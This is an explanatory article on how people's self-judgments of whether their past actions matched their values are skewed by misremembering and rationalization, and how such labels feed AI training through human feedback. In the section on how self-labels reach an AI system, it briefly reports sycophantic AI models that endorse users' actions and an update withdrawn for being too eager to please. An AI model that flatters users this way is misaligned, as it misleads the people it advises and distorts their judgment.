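# Self-assessment bias when people label whether their own past actions matched their values

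## What a self-label is and where error can enter

A self-label is a person's judgment of their own action. People make these judgments whenever they look back at something they did and decide whether it was right, and AI developers can collect them as training data. Self-assessment bias is a skew in these judgments, often in the person's own favor, caused by how people remember, justify and excuse what they did.

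Suppose an emergency doctor values respecting her patients' informed wishes, and said so in a statement of principles she wrote when she took the job. She examines a man with chest pain. The first tests are reassuring, and she puts his risk of a serious cardiac event in the next thirty days at 2%. She tells him the figure and offers him a bed and more tests. He wants to leave, and she sends him home. A month later, a researcher asks her whether the decision matched her value, and she says yes.

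The doctor's "yes" is a self-label. If a colleague who had no part in the case reads the chart and answers the same question, that answer is an outside label, a judgment of the same action by someone who did not take it. Both answers are also value-alignment labels, meaning judgments of whether, or how far, an action matched a stated value. This is a narrower question than whether the decision was good. The doctor could think the discharge was medically unwise and still say, without contradiction, that it honored her patient's wishes.

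The 2% is realistic. Emergency doctors commonly assess chest pain patients with the HEART score, which covers history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle leaks into the blood). *Non–ST-Elevation Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a clinical policy of the American College of Emergency Physicians, gives a rate of missed major cardiac events between 0% and 2% over thirty days for patients with low scores. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* cites a meta-analysis of more than 11,000 patients that put the rate at 1.6% in the low-risk group.

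### Three reference standards

Calling a label wrong requires a reference standard to check it against. A value-alignment label has three plausible standards, and the same label for a discharge can be correct under one and wrong under another.

The most direct standard is the value as the person stated it before acting. The doctor wrote that she respects informed wishes, and the man wished to leave, so the discharge matches her value provided his wish was informed. That condition is harder to check than it looks. Emergency patients being evaluated for a possible heart problem are rarely aware of their own risk, according to *Effectiveness of the Chest Pain Choice decision aid in emergency department patients*, the protocol for a randomized trial. Information also changes what patients choose. *The Fast and the Furious*, a review of methods for assessing low-risk chest pain, describes an earlier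 single-center trial in which some patients used a pictogram to go through their risks and options. Those patients chose admission for further testing less often than patients who received usual care, by 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 31). If our patient heard "2%" but understood nothing about his risk, his wish was not informed, and the discharge did not match the doctor's stated value. Her principle also sets no level of risk at which she should stop deferring to the patient.

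Independent judges could decide instead whether an action matched the person's values. They have no stake in the case, but they bring their own thresholds. In *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021) asked attendees at a 2018 emergency medicine conference what rate of missed cardiac events they would accept. Of 509 respondents, 29% would accept a rate of 1% to 2%, and 47% would accept no more than 0.1%. The college's policy, published after the poll, assumed that most patients and providers would agree to 1% to 2%. If three randomly chosen respondents voted on the risk alone, a majority would approve a discharge at that risk about one time in five at best. The respondents were a convenience sample, and they were asked about risk rather than patients' wishes. Still, a panel asked whether the doctor respected her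 patient's wishes may well judge the risk instead.

The remaining standard is what a careful person would have done with the same information, so the outcome doesn't count. For low-risk patients in whom doctors have ruled out a heart attack, ACEP advises against routine further testing before discharge and recommends follow-up within one to two weeks. It also recognizes the physician's judgment and the patient's preferences. A careful doctor could therefore have sent this man home, but would have arranged the follow-up. If our doctor forgot to arrange it, she did what her patient wanted but fell short of this standard.

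A gap between self-labels and outside labels therefore does not by itself measure bias. When the doctor says yes and the panel says no, she may be judging herself too leniently, or the panel may be more cautious than the value requires. She may also know something that isn't in the chart, such as how well the man explained the risk back to her.

### From the act to the label

*Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) summarizes survey researchers' model of how people answer questions. A respondent understands the question, retrieves relevant memories, integrates them into an answer and maps that answer onto the available options. The paper also notes that surveys usually ask people about themselves, while data labelers usually judge something else, such as a photo or a product review. A self-label enters a dataset like any other annotation, but the person giving it is reporting on herself,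 so the known weaknesses of survey answers apply to it.

Once the doctor has understood the question, she has four things to do, and a different error can enter at each.

1. Recall the act: she may remember doing or saying something other than what she did.
2. Recall what she knew: the result may color her memory of how likely it seemed.
3. Apply the value: she may bend the value, or the reasons for the act, until they fit.
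4. Report: she may change the answer before she gives it.

Errors in recalling the act include ordinary forgetting and motivated misremembering, which is remembering the act as more flattering than it was. Another is choice blindness, which is failing to notice when someone presents a choice you didn't make as your own. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed this with people doing AI annotation work. Participants picked the better of two AI responses, and on some trials the next page displayed the other response as their pick, but most did not object. They had just compared two unfamiliar texts in which they had no stake. A doctor recalling a patient from a month ago has more reason to remember but also more time to forget, so the experiment shows that the error exists, but not how often it would affect her.

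Two further errors, which are easy to confuse, come from knowing the result. Hindsight bias is believing, after learning the result, that it was more predictable than it was. If the man had a heart attack in the second week, the doctor may now remember his electrocardiogram as slightly worrying and the risk as much higher than 2%. If he is fine, she may remember the risk as negligible. Outcome bias is giving the result too much weight when judging the quality of a decision, and it can occur even if she remembers the 2% exactly.

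The result is some evidence about the quality of the doctor's medical judgment, but a good result is very weak evidence. If careful doctors discharge patients at a 2% risk of a heart attack within a month and careless ones at 4%, a heart attack doubles the odds that the doctor was careless, while an uneventful month lowers those odds by only about 2%. The result has almost no bearing on whether the doctor respected an informed wish, because whether the man understood his risk was settled before the result occurred.

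Rationalization is finding reasons after a choice that make it look better than it did at the time. Perhaps the department was full that evening and the doctor was glad to free a bed, but a month later she remembers only her respect for the patient's autonomy. Psychologists have often traced this to dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own beliefs. Rationalization is a particular hazard for value-alignment labels because people are asked whether an act fit a named value, which they can then adopt as a flattering reason for the act.

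The steps can happen out of order. Eckman and colleagues observe that respondents can backtrack, and that seeing the answer options can bring new memories to mind or change how they read the question. A doctor already leaning toward yes may think back to the evening in question and remember the patient as calmer and better informed than he was.

### Random error, systematic error and lying

Random error is error that averages out over many labels. The doctor misreads the scale, or answers at the end of a long shift, and her rating lands too high one day and too low the next. Systematic error leans one way and remains however many labels one collects. A simple way to write this is

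y = v + b + e

where y is the label, v is the rating that the reference standard would give, b is the systematic error and e is the random error, which has an average of zero. If a researcher averages n independent labels, the random part shrinks to roughly its typical size divided by the square root of n. The systematic part stays at b. Say that doctors rate past decisions on a seven-point scale, that a single rating is typically off by one point at random, and that every rating is also half a point too generous. With 100 ratings the random error in the average is down to about a tenth of a point, and with 10,000 it is down to a hundredth. The half point is still there.

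Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback. A developer can estimate precision by asking for the same judgment several times and measuring how much the answers vary. Repetition doesn't reveal bias, because a doctor who says yes every time may be consistently right or consistently wrong. Metz and colleagues note that bias is difficult to measure without a reference, and they suggest comparing people's feedback with cases that already have trusted labels. For value-alignment labels, a developer would first have to choose among the reference standards above.

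Averaging can also hide systematic error. Outcome bias raises labels when things went well and lowers them when things went badly, so the two effects may partly cancel in the average of a mixed set of cases. The individual labels are still wrong, in a pattern that a model can learn.

Bias is different from lying to look good. A biased doctor believes her yes, while a lying doctor thinks the answer is no but says yes because her department head will see the form. Eckman and colleagues place this kind of lying at the last step, where respondents sometimes alter a true answer to avoid revealing sensitive information. The two may look identical in a dataset, since both produce labels that lean toward yes. They probably need different remedies, though, because confidentiality removes a reason to lie but doesn't help someone whose memory has already changed.

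### How self-labels reach an AI system

Developers use human judgments to shape AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025) describes the basic procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. They show people two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one each person judges better. They use these records, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people will favor and expresses the prediction as a score. The language model then produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert describes this as one part of a larger set of training methods today. Wu points out that the procedure assumes the recorded judgments reflect stable preferences.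 Aggregating the judgments can deal with random noise, but structured errors are hard to remove with the usual corrections.

In most preference data, people judge the quality of a text and have no personal stake in the answer, but they do have a stake when the text is about them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with an AI model over eight rounds. In half of the conditions, the model tended to endorse the user's actions, and in the other half it did not. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been, which is a self-label, and rated the quality of the AI's responses. Those who had talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and rated its responses about 9% higher in quality.

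This experiment provides evidence about people judging their own conduct, which is uncommon in this field. However, the researchers built it around types of conflict in which an online community had voted that the person was in the wrong, and those votes are outsiders' labels of other people's conflicts. The experiment therefore measures how far an AI can move a self-label, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate the self-label was to begin with.

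Ratings of responses matter as much as self-labels. A user who gives a thumbs-up to "you did the right thing" is partly rating the answer and partly rating herself, and the developer cannot separate the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT‑4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. It concluded that user feedback can favor agreeable responses, and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than it had realized. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses as an open question. Separating the roles might reduce flattery, but it is impractical in a long conversation, where someone has to pick a response before the exchange can continue.

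Self-labels could also enter training data more openly. A hospital that wanted an AI system to advise on discharges might reasonably ask its doctors to grade their own past decisions, because they know things about each case that aren't in the charts. Our doctor's "yes" would then become a training example, and the system would learn to treat similar discharges as consistent with respect for patients.

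A personal assistant might log its user's choices about money or time and ask her to mark the ones she endorses, so that it can imitate those and drop the rest. Choice blindness directly threatens this design because she may endorse an incorrect entry. Independent judges are also little help in checking how she should have spent her own Sunday. The main remaining check is the value she stated beforehand, which the developer has only if someone asked her before she made the choices.

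## Misremembering one's own choices

To label her choice, the doctor first has to remember what she did. If her memory is vague, she may know that she discharged the man but not whether she asked him to repeat the risk back to her. She then has to guess, which mostly adds random error because a guess can be wrong in either direction. Her memory can also be distorted, so that she recalls asking when she didn't. Distortion adds systematic error if it tends to flatter the person.

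The best evidence that people remember their own choices too favorably comes from *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 3,190 people for five experiments and analyzed data from 2,235. Most of those excluded were online participants who failed comprehension checks or doubted the setup. The work is unusually relevant to self-labels because participants recalled their own conduct, and in four of the experiments they had first stated the standard it should meet.

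### Five splits and a surprise test

Each participant made five decisions about how to split a sum of money, with a different stranger each time. The sums were 10 to 30 Swiss francs in the laboratory and 10 to 30 cents online. Participants then spent about five minutes on a numeracy test, followed by an unannounced memory test in which they had to recall the average percentage they had given away. In the first two experiments, they earned five francs for an answer close to the truth. In the later ones, the bonus shrank with every percentage point of error.

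In Experiment 1, people recalled giving more than they had. The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.23 (d measures a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). The bias was clear only in the stingier half of the sample, but its size did not differ significantly between the two halves.

One possible reason is that a small gift doesn't feel selfish to someone who thinks it is fair. From Experiment 2 onward, the researchers asked participants, before they made any choices, for the least generous split they would consider acceptable. This let the researchers compare people who gave less than their own standard with people who met it. The table shows how strongly each group was biased toward remembering themselves as more generous than they had been.

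| Experiment | People analyzed | Broke own standard (d) | Kept own standard (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, laboratory | 234 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 3, online | 604 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 4a, online, free choice | 709 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 4b, online, forced choice | 579 | 0.28 | 0.02 |

When people chose freely, between 24% and 33% of them broke their own standard, and those who did remembered themselves, as a group, as more generous than they had been. People who kept their standard showed no such bias, even those who gave little because they had set a low standard. Breaking one's own standard therefore predicted the error better than giving little did. The findings also held when the researchers excluded people who gave nothing, who could only err by remembering that they gave more.

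### Motive or reconstruction

These results could also arise without any motive to feel better, because someone whose memory has faded may fill the gap with what they think is fair. If I believe in giving 40% and can't recall what I gave, 40% is a sensible guess, but it will be too high if I gave 20% and too low if I gave 60%. Carlson and colleagues therefore looked at people who had given more than their standard required, 69 in Experiment 2 and 207 in Experiment 3. When these people misremembered, their errors were about as likely to point away from the standard as toward it, whereas the errors of people who had given too little pointed toward it more often than chance would predict.

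Experiment 4b tested the motive more directly. The researchers gave each new participant the five splits that someone in Experiment 4a had freely chosen, and the new participant had to move a slider to exactly those amounts. Both people therefore had the same numbers to remember. Ratings of personal responsibility averaged 6.3 on a seven-point scale among people who had chosen their splits and 2.1 among those who had been assigned them.

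In the 181 pairs where the free chooser had broken their own standard, the free choosers overestimated their generosity (d = 0.42), while their partners showed no significant bias (d = 0.11). These sets of numbers were harder to remember than others, but that difficulty led the partners to make errors in no clear direction. This is good evidence that the free choosers' bias comes from having made the choice.

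In the other comparison, 217 of the forced participants were assigned splits that fell below the standard they had stated, and they recalled giving more than they had (d = 0.28). A simple motive account would predict no bias here, because they had not chosen the splits. The researchers then divided them by how responsible they felt. The 138 who reported no responsibility showed no bias (d = 0.05), while the 79 who reported some showed a clear one (d = 0.50).

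Carlson and colleagues read this as support for the motive, though they concede that the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another problem is that participants rated their responsibility after the memory test, so someone who remembered a generous split may simply have been more willing to take credit for it. I would put more weight on the yoked pairs than on this comparison between groups.

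The participants were probably misremembering, though lying isn't impossible. Lying would have cost them money, their choices were anonymous, and the researchers already had the true figures. Scores on a questionnaire measuring the tendency to give socially desirable answers also explained little or nothing of what they reported.

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication. Saucet and Villeval (2019) ran the closest experiment, in which they also had people divide money and later paid them for accurate recall. Participants remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones, and the gap disappeared when a computer had made the choices at random. However, their errors did not tend to make them seem more generous than they had been. Two teams' results therefore support selective memory for one's own generosity, but the evidence for flattering errors comes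 mainly from one team, which found them repeatedly.

### Do people forget what they did wrong?

A better-known claim is that people forget their unethical acts. Kouchaki and Gino (2016) reported nine studies of what they called unethical amnesia. In one, participants rolled a die for money, and some could cheat undetected. Two days later, those who could cheat reported remembering the game less clearly than the others.

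People can remember an event less vividly and still remember it accurately. Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, point out that eight of the nine studies measured only how people experienced their memories, such as how vivid they were. In the other study, 88 participants read a first-person story about a chemistry exam in which the narrator either cheated or resisted the temptation. A week later they answered 18 true-or-false questions about details common to both versions. Those who had read the honest version averaged 15.2 correct answers and the others 14.4, a difference that barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

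Stanley and colleagues tried three times to find this difference, each time with more than two and a half times as many people as the original study. In their closest replication, readers of the cheating story did slightly better (13.2 against 12.5). A second attempt found almost no difference, as did a third that used a new story about a driver who hits a parked car. All of these studies used imagined acts, so the failed replications are weak evidence about people who have actually cheated.

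Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, tested a different part of the claim. They repeated 26 published online experiments, most of them chosen by having social scientists bet on which would replicate. The bettors rated Kouchaki and Gino's work among the least likely to replicate, and it didn't, according to FORRT's public replication record, *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*. The original sample for this test was 258 people, so it must have been one of the eight studies that relied on people's ratings of their own memories, rather than the 88-person accuracy study.

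Some evidence still suggests that people remember their wrongs less clearly. In *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed*, participants rated memories of their own wrongs as less vivid than memories of acts they thought right. But the wrongs were also older, which could account for at least part of the difference. Participants also described the wrongs as less intentional, which matters if people are labeling what they meant to do. People may remember serious wrongs differently. Stanley and colleagues cite interviews with 105 convicted offenders, half of whom had repeated, intrusive memories of their crimes.

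Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2022), in *Registered report*, measured how vividly and accurately people remembered lies they had actually told. The 230 participants rolled a virtual die 20 times and reported each result to a supposed partner. Some lost money whenever their report did not match the partner's number, while for others a match only gave the partner a point. The software recorded every true roll. Two days later, liars rated their memories as no less vivid than honest participants did, but they made more factual errors, with an average of 20.5 compared with 17.9.

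That difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the stronger incentive hardly changed how many people lied (38% against 35%), so liars and honest participants may have differed from the start. Liars also had a harder test, because they had to remember both what they rolled and what they reported, which were the same numbers for honest participants. The researchers measured the size of errors but not their direction, so the result shows less accurate memory but not whether the errors made anyone look better.

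### When another decision lies ahead

Forgetting may depend on what a person has to do next. Galeotti, Saucet and Villeval (2020), in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives*, distinguished forgetting in order to feel moral from forgetting in order to have an excuse. Their 1,322 participants played 20 rounds of a game in which they silently picked one of six squares, saw a number appear in each, and reported the number in the square they had picked. Higher numbers paid more, and nobody could check the reports. The researchers inferred cheating from reports that were improbably high overall.

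Three weeks later, the participants had to recall how often they had reported each number, with a bonus for accuracy. Before the test, some learned that they could give up part of their earnings afterward, and the instructions encouraged them to do so if they had cheated. The others learned that they would not have this option.

The researchers measured how far the average number people recalled fell below the average they had reported. Honest participants were off by almost nothing, and cheaters who had no decision to make about the money were off by 0.29. Control participants, who had clicked on their squares openly and could not cheat, were also off by 0.29 when their lists were equally lopsided. Motivated forgetting is therefore not needed to explain that error, since lopsided lists are hard to remember and people guess toward the middle. Only cheaters who still had to decide about the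 money did worse, with an error of 0.54. These figures exclude participants who reported a six every time. Those participants erred by only 0.26 when they still had to decide about the money, perhaps because people who cheat that openly don't need an excuse.

The pattern was weaker when Galeotti and colleagues ran the game and the memory test on the same day with 1,005 new participants. Cheaters with a decision ahead again made the largest errors, and only their errors clearly exceeded the control group's. But their errors did not differ significantly from those of cheaters without a decision ahead.

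This is hard to reconcile with Carlson and colleagues' finding that participants misremembered even though they faced no later moral decision. The results may differ because Galeotti and colleagues sorted people by what they reported, not by a standard each person had set. Someone who inflates a number in an online game and thinks it harmless has broken no value of their own and has no reason to forget. If the cheaters included such people, they would have diluted any bias among those who felt guilty. The tasks and delays also differed, so this is only a guess. Still, it would be prudent to ask the doctor what happened before telling her that a "no" means she has to call the patient and apologize.

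### Flattering errors without a motive

People can also misremember choices that have no moral content, even within minutes. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *I would not have done that*, ran three experiments with 500 people in total. In the first, players searched a grid for hidden black squares and lost a point for each white square they touched. A little over two minutes after the first round ended, the researchers showed them where the black squares had been and offered up to $2 for repeating their original guesses, including the mistakes. Players had touched 13.8 white squares on average, but touched only 8.6 in the replay. They were partly aware of this, since 60% said they had touched fewer white squares the second time. A separate group, asked only to estimate how many white squares they had touched, gave an average of 7.3, when the true average was 12.5.

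Forgetting any guess would make a player look better in this game, so the researchers designed another in which everyone had to recall the same number of choices. Players picked one of three boxes in each of 60 rounds, looking for gems. They later reproduced 70% of their winning picks and 63% of their losing ones. One position never held gems, and players learned only gradually to avoid it. But when they reconstructed their picks, they avoided it almost from the first round.

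Sawa and colleagues conclude that people combine what they remember deciding with what they think they would have decided and what they would decide now. This can happen even when people have no need to protect their self-image. Suppose our doctor has since improved her practice by routinely having patients repeat their risk back to her. When asked about the man with chest pain, she may wrongly remember him doing so because that is how she works now. This error would make her past conduct look better than it was.

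Misremembering can also make people look worse than they were. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychological Consequences of Advice Giving*, had students in China advise another person in scenarios where the better advice for that person cost the adviser money. After solving mazes for eight minutes, the advisers saw the scenarios again and recalled what they had advised. Those who had been mostly selfish recalled giving more altruistic advice than they had. When altruism was expensive, the most altruistic advisers recalled giving less than they had. Wang and colleagues suggest that remembering a smaller sacrifice reduces regret.

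Simple forgetting could produce much of this. Say an adviser gave k altruistic recommendations out of 12 and misremembers each of the 12 with probability p. On average she will recall

k + p(12 − 2k)

altruistic recommendations. If p is 10%, an adviser who gave two will recall 2.8, and one who gave ten will recall 9.2. The selfish adviser appears to flatter herself and the altruist to sell herself short, though both have made the same kind of random mistake. In the study with 12 expensive choices, the errors roughly followed this pattern, turning from positive to negative near the middle of the range.

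Advisers forgot altruistic advice more often when it was expensive, and selfish advice more often when altruism was cheap, which random mistakes alone would not explain. But the same pattern would appear if people filled gaps in their memory with whatever most advisers do at that price, a possibility that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They did not pay for accurate recall, and unlike Carlson's study, theirs had no yoked group to separate the two explanations.

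### The act that the label describes

If the doctor remembers a conversation that never took place, her "yes" may be a sincere and even correct judgment of the act she remembers, but it is the wrong label for what she did. Stating her value in advance, a safeguard discussed in a later section, would not prevent this mistake. Carlson's participants had declared their standards minutes earlier and still misremembered what they gave. Stating a value beforehand sets the standard for judging the act, but a record of the act is still needed to show what was done.

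The direction of the error may also depend on how old the act is. Stanley and De Brigard (2019) argue that when people do remember their transgressions, they contrast older ones with recent ones to see themselves as improving. A doctor may therefore be quite willing to answer "no" when asked whether something she did as a trainee matched her values. This differs from changing one's attitude to a choice after making it, which can happen even when the memory is accurate.

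Developers would add another distortion if they let people choose which of their actions to label. *Morality across time* describes research by Berntsen and colleagues, who prompted people for memories in several ways and found that the memories with moral content were mostly about the person's own good deeds. A dataset built from such memories would contain too few violations even if people labeled every action accurately.

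The violations that did get in would be the hardest cases to label correctly. Carlson and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had met their standards, so it is an inference that misremembering would affect the labels. Suppose a doctor labels 100 past decisions, 30 of which broke her value, and she remembers a quarter of those 30 favorably enough to label them matches. If she labels the other 70 correctly, more than 92% of her labels are right. A developer who saw only that figure would be reassured, even though a quarter of the violations are mislabeled. On a graded scale, the errors might be even harder to see, because remembering an action as only slightly better than it was can make a clear violation look like a near miss.

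## Rationalizing a choice after making it

Suppose the doctor correctly remembers that she sent the man home without asking him to repeat the risk back to her, and that the department was full. She may still come to believe that the discharge matched her value, because her label depends on how she interprets the act as well as on what she remembers.

### Why judgments might follow acts

The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting beliefs, and they reduce the discomfort by revising whichever one is easier to change. People can't easily deny having done something, so they tend to change their opinion of it instead.

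Festinger's theory puts the amount of dissonance at

D / (D + C)

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with the act, and C is the total weight of the thoughts that support it. More important thoughts weigh more. Say the doctor gives a weight of 3 to "he may not have understood the risk" and a weight of 1 to "he wanted to leave." Her dissonance is 3/4. If she adds a supporting thought with a weight of 2, such as "he asked sensible questions," it falls to 3/6. It falls just as far if she decides that understanding matters less and cuts the 3 to a 1. The weights are invented, but they illustrate how she could feel better about the discharge without learning anything new about it.

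The main rival to dissonance theory is self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. Bem argued that people often infer their attitudes from their behavior, much as an observer would. The doctor might reason, without feeling any discomfort, that she let the man go when he asked, so she must care about patients' wishes. Either process could lead her to answer "yes" on the form, but dissonance should mainly distort labels for acts that troubled her, while self-perception could also affect labels for acts she never worried about.

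### Three ways to make an act fit

People who remember an act correctly can still redescribe it, change the value it was supposed to meet, or play down their responsibility for it. Researchers have experimental evidence for all three, but much of it comes from small samples or from tasks very different from judging one's own conduct.

A doctor who discharges a patient may be able to say truthfully both "I freed a bed" and "I let him leave when he wanted to," but only the second sounds like the doctor's value. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018) reported that dissonance leads people to think in more abstract terms, which would make them more likely to redescribe a choice this way. For example, the doctor might remember the evening as "respecting autonomy" rather than the more concrete "signing the form before the next ambulance arrived."

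People also misremember the options they chose between. They credit the chosen option with good features it didn't have and the rejected option with bad ones, a bias psychologists call choice-supportive memory. Henkel and Mather (2007) asked participants to choose between options such as two used cars. A week later, they told participants which option they had chosen, sometimes falsely, and asked them to match a list of features to the options. Participants matched the features in favor of the option they believed they had chosen, even when they had actually picked the other one. The choices were hypothetical, but the doctor could likewise remember correctly that she chose discharge and still recall the case for it as stronger than it was.

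Changing the value is harder to detect, because the person may go on using the same words. The doctor's principle was to respect informed wishes, and over time she may drop "informed." Tookey (2021), in *Self-Serving Bias in Moral Values*, tested whether people assign more moral worth to qualities they believe they have. Participants took a fake personality test that randomly rated half of them high in strong will and low in idealism, and the other half the reverse. The 257 people who found their result accurate gave their "high" trait an average moral value of 5.13 on a seven-point scale and their "low" trait 4.63 (d = 0.44). A later experiment replicated the effect, but it did not appear when Tookey used types of intelligence instead of personality traits.

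An experiment by DeScioli and colleagues (2014), which Tookey describes, is closer to a self-label because participants judged an act rather than a trait. They worked in pairs, with one doing the hard task of typing and the other the easy task of checking. The typist then chose whether to split the pay equally or keep 75%. Most typists took the 75% and judged that split fairer, while checkers thought an equal split was fairer. In a follow-up, participants judged the fairness of both splits before they knew their roles and again after the work. Their views shifted sharply toward whichever split paid them more. Money may have driven this more than any wish to justify a past act, but typists were judging their own decision, and their earlier answers showed that their standard had changed.

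The doctor could also say that the department was full and she had little choice. Gosling, Denizeau and Oberlé (2006) argued that denying responsibility is another way of reducing dissonance, and tested the idea in three experiments in which people argued for a position they opposed. Each condition had only 13 to 16 people, according to *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). Pressure from a crowded department may excuse the discharge, but it doesn't make the patient's wish any better informed. The accurate value-alignment label would be "no, but I had little choice," which a yes-or-no form can't record.

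### The free-choice experiment and its flaw

Much of the evidence that choosing changes people's opinions comes from the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. It has three steps:

1. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters or snacks.
2. They choose between two items that they rated about equally.
3. They rate the whole set again.

After choosing between two items, people typically rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Researchers add the increase and the decrease together and call the total the spread. For about fifty years they treated a positive spread as a sign of dissonance. They reasoned that giving up an item nearly as good as the chosen one is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it was worse.

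Chen and Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment will produce a positive spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for print A and 4 for print B, but by chance she rates both 5. She picks A when offered the two because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 6 and 4.

| | True liking | First rating | Second rating, on average | Change |
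|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print A, chosen | 6 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Print B, rejected | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The participant chose A because she already preferred it, though her first ratings didn't show this. The experimenter records a spread of 2 and wrongly concludes that choosing A made her like it more.

She might sometimes pick B by mistake, which would give a spread of −2. If she picks A with probability p, the average spread is

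2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

At p = 0.9, the average is 1.6. It is zero only when p is 0.5, that is, when her choice has nothing to do with what she likes.

Chen and Risen's proof also covers items that start at different ratings. Suppose many people each initially rate A one point above B. If their preferences are stable and the ratings are unbiased, the average gap will still be one point the second time. But the people who chose A like it more, relative to B, than the people who chose B do. So the second gap must average more than one point among those who chose A and less than one point among those who chose B. In both groups, the chosen item's average rating has risen relative to the other's, though nobody's preferences have changed. This happens whenever ratings and choices both partly reflect preferences and ratings contain some error.

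The usual controls didn't help. Some researchers used a comparison group that rated everything twice without choosing. They dropped the choosers who picked their lower-rated item, about a quarter of them, but couldn't drop the equivalent people from the comparison group because nobody in it had made a choice. Other researchers compared close choices with easy ones, which should cause little dissonance. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated both kinds with fixed preferences. Close choices still produced a clear spread and easy ones produced almost none, as dissonance theory predicts.

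The flaw also undermined an experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). Children who had picked sticker A over an equally rated sticker B then chose between B and an equally rated sticker C. They took B 37% of the time. Children whose preferences never changed would take B about a third of the time, because a child who prefers A to B can rank the three stickers in only three ways (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C ranks above B in two of them. The result therefore doesn't show that rejecting B made the children like it less.

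### What remained after the correction

Chen and Risen addressed this by having some participants choose only after they had ranked everything twice. Their choice still reveals what they preferred, but it can't have caused a change that came before it. In the first experiment, 80 people ranked 15 art prints and chose between the ones they had placed seventh and ninth. The spread was 2.20 places for people who chose between the two rankings and 1.75 for people who chose after both, but the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, the researchers made the choice matter more by promising 100 people the print they picked. The spreads were 1.94 and 0.94 (p = 0.06). The artifact could therefore explain about four-fifths of the spread in the first experiment and half in the second.

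In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues that Izuma and Murayama review, participants thought they were choosing between two vacation destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings of letters, so their choices could not reflect their preferences. Participants still came to prefer the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not those a computer chose for them. The evidence was thin, since the comparison reached significance only on a one-tailed test.

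Alós-Ferrer and colleagues took two items with equal ratings and paired one with a better item and the other with a worse one, so that the first would probably be rejected and the second would probably be chosen. Participants never chose between the two equally rated items. The main analysis dropped any set of items in which a participant made an unexpected choice, and Izuma and Murayama point out that this lets some of the artifact back in. The ratings still moved apart when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues kept all the items.

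In 2013, Izuma and Murayama combined the four usable studies they had and found an effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) analyzed 43 artifact-free studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that publication bias explained it. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but somewhat less than the older experiments suggested.

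It is less clear when the change happens. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had people rate snacks one at a time, then side by side while choosing between them, then one at a time again. The ratings moved apart before participants reported their choice and moved partway back afterward, which doesn't look like rationalization. Participants may have worked out what they liked by thinking about the snacks. That can't explain the result of Sharot and colleagues, whose participants had no real options to think about, so both processes may occur.

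No one in these experiments was asked whether a choice was right, but the results suggest that self-labels for close calls deserve more suspicion than self-labels for easy ones. If the doctor had found it hard to decide between discharge and admission, her opinion of discharge would have been more likely to improve after she chose it.

### Writing against one's own view

Induced-compliance experiments resemble value labeling more closely than experiments with posters and snacks do, because participants act against an opinion they already hold. Researchers typically ask students to write in favor of a policy they oppose, reminding some that they are free to refuse and simply telling others to begin, and then measure their opinion of the policy. Dissonance theory has traditionally predicted a larger shift among students who feel free to refuse, because the others can blame the instructions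 for what they wrote. In Croyle and Cooper's (1983) version, the effect was very large (d = 2.40), but there were only ten people in each condition.

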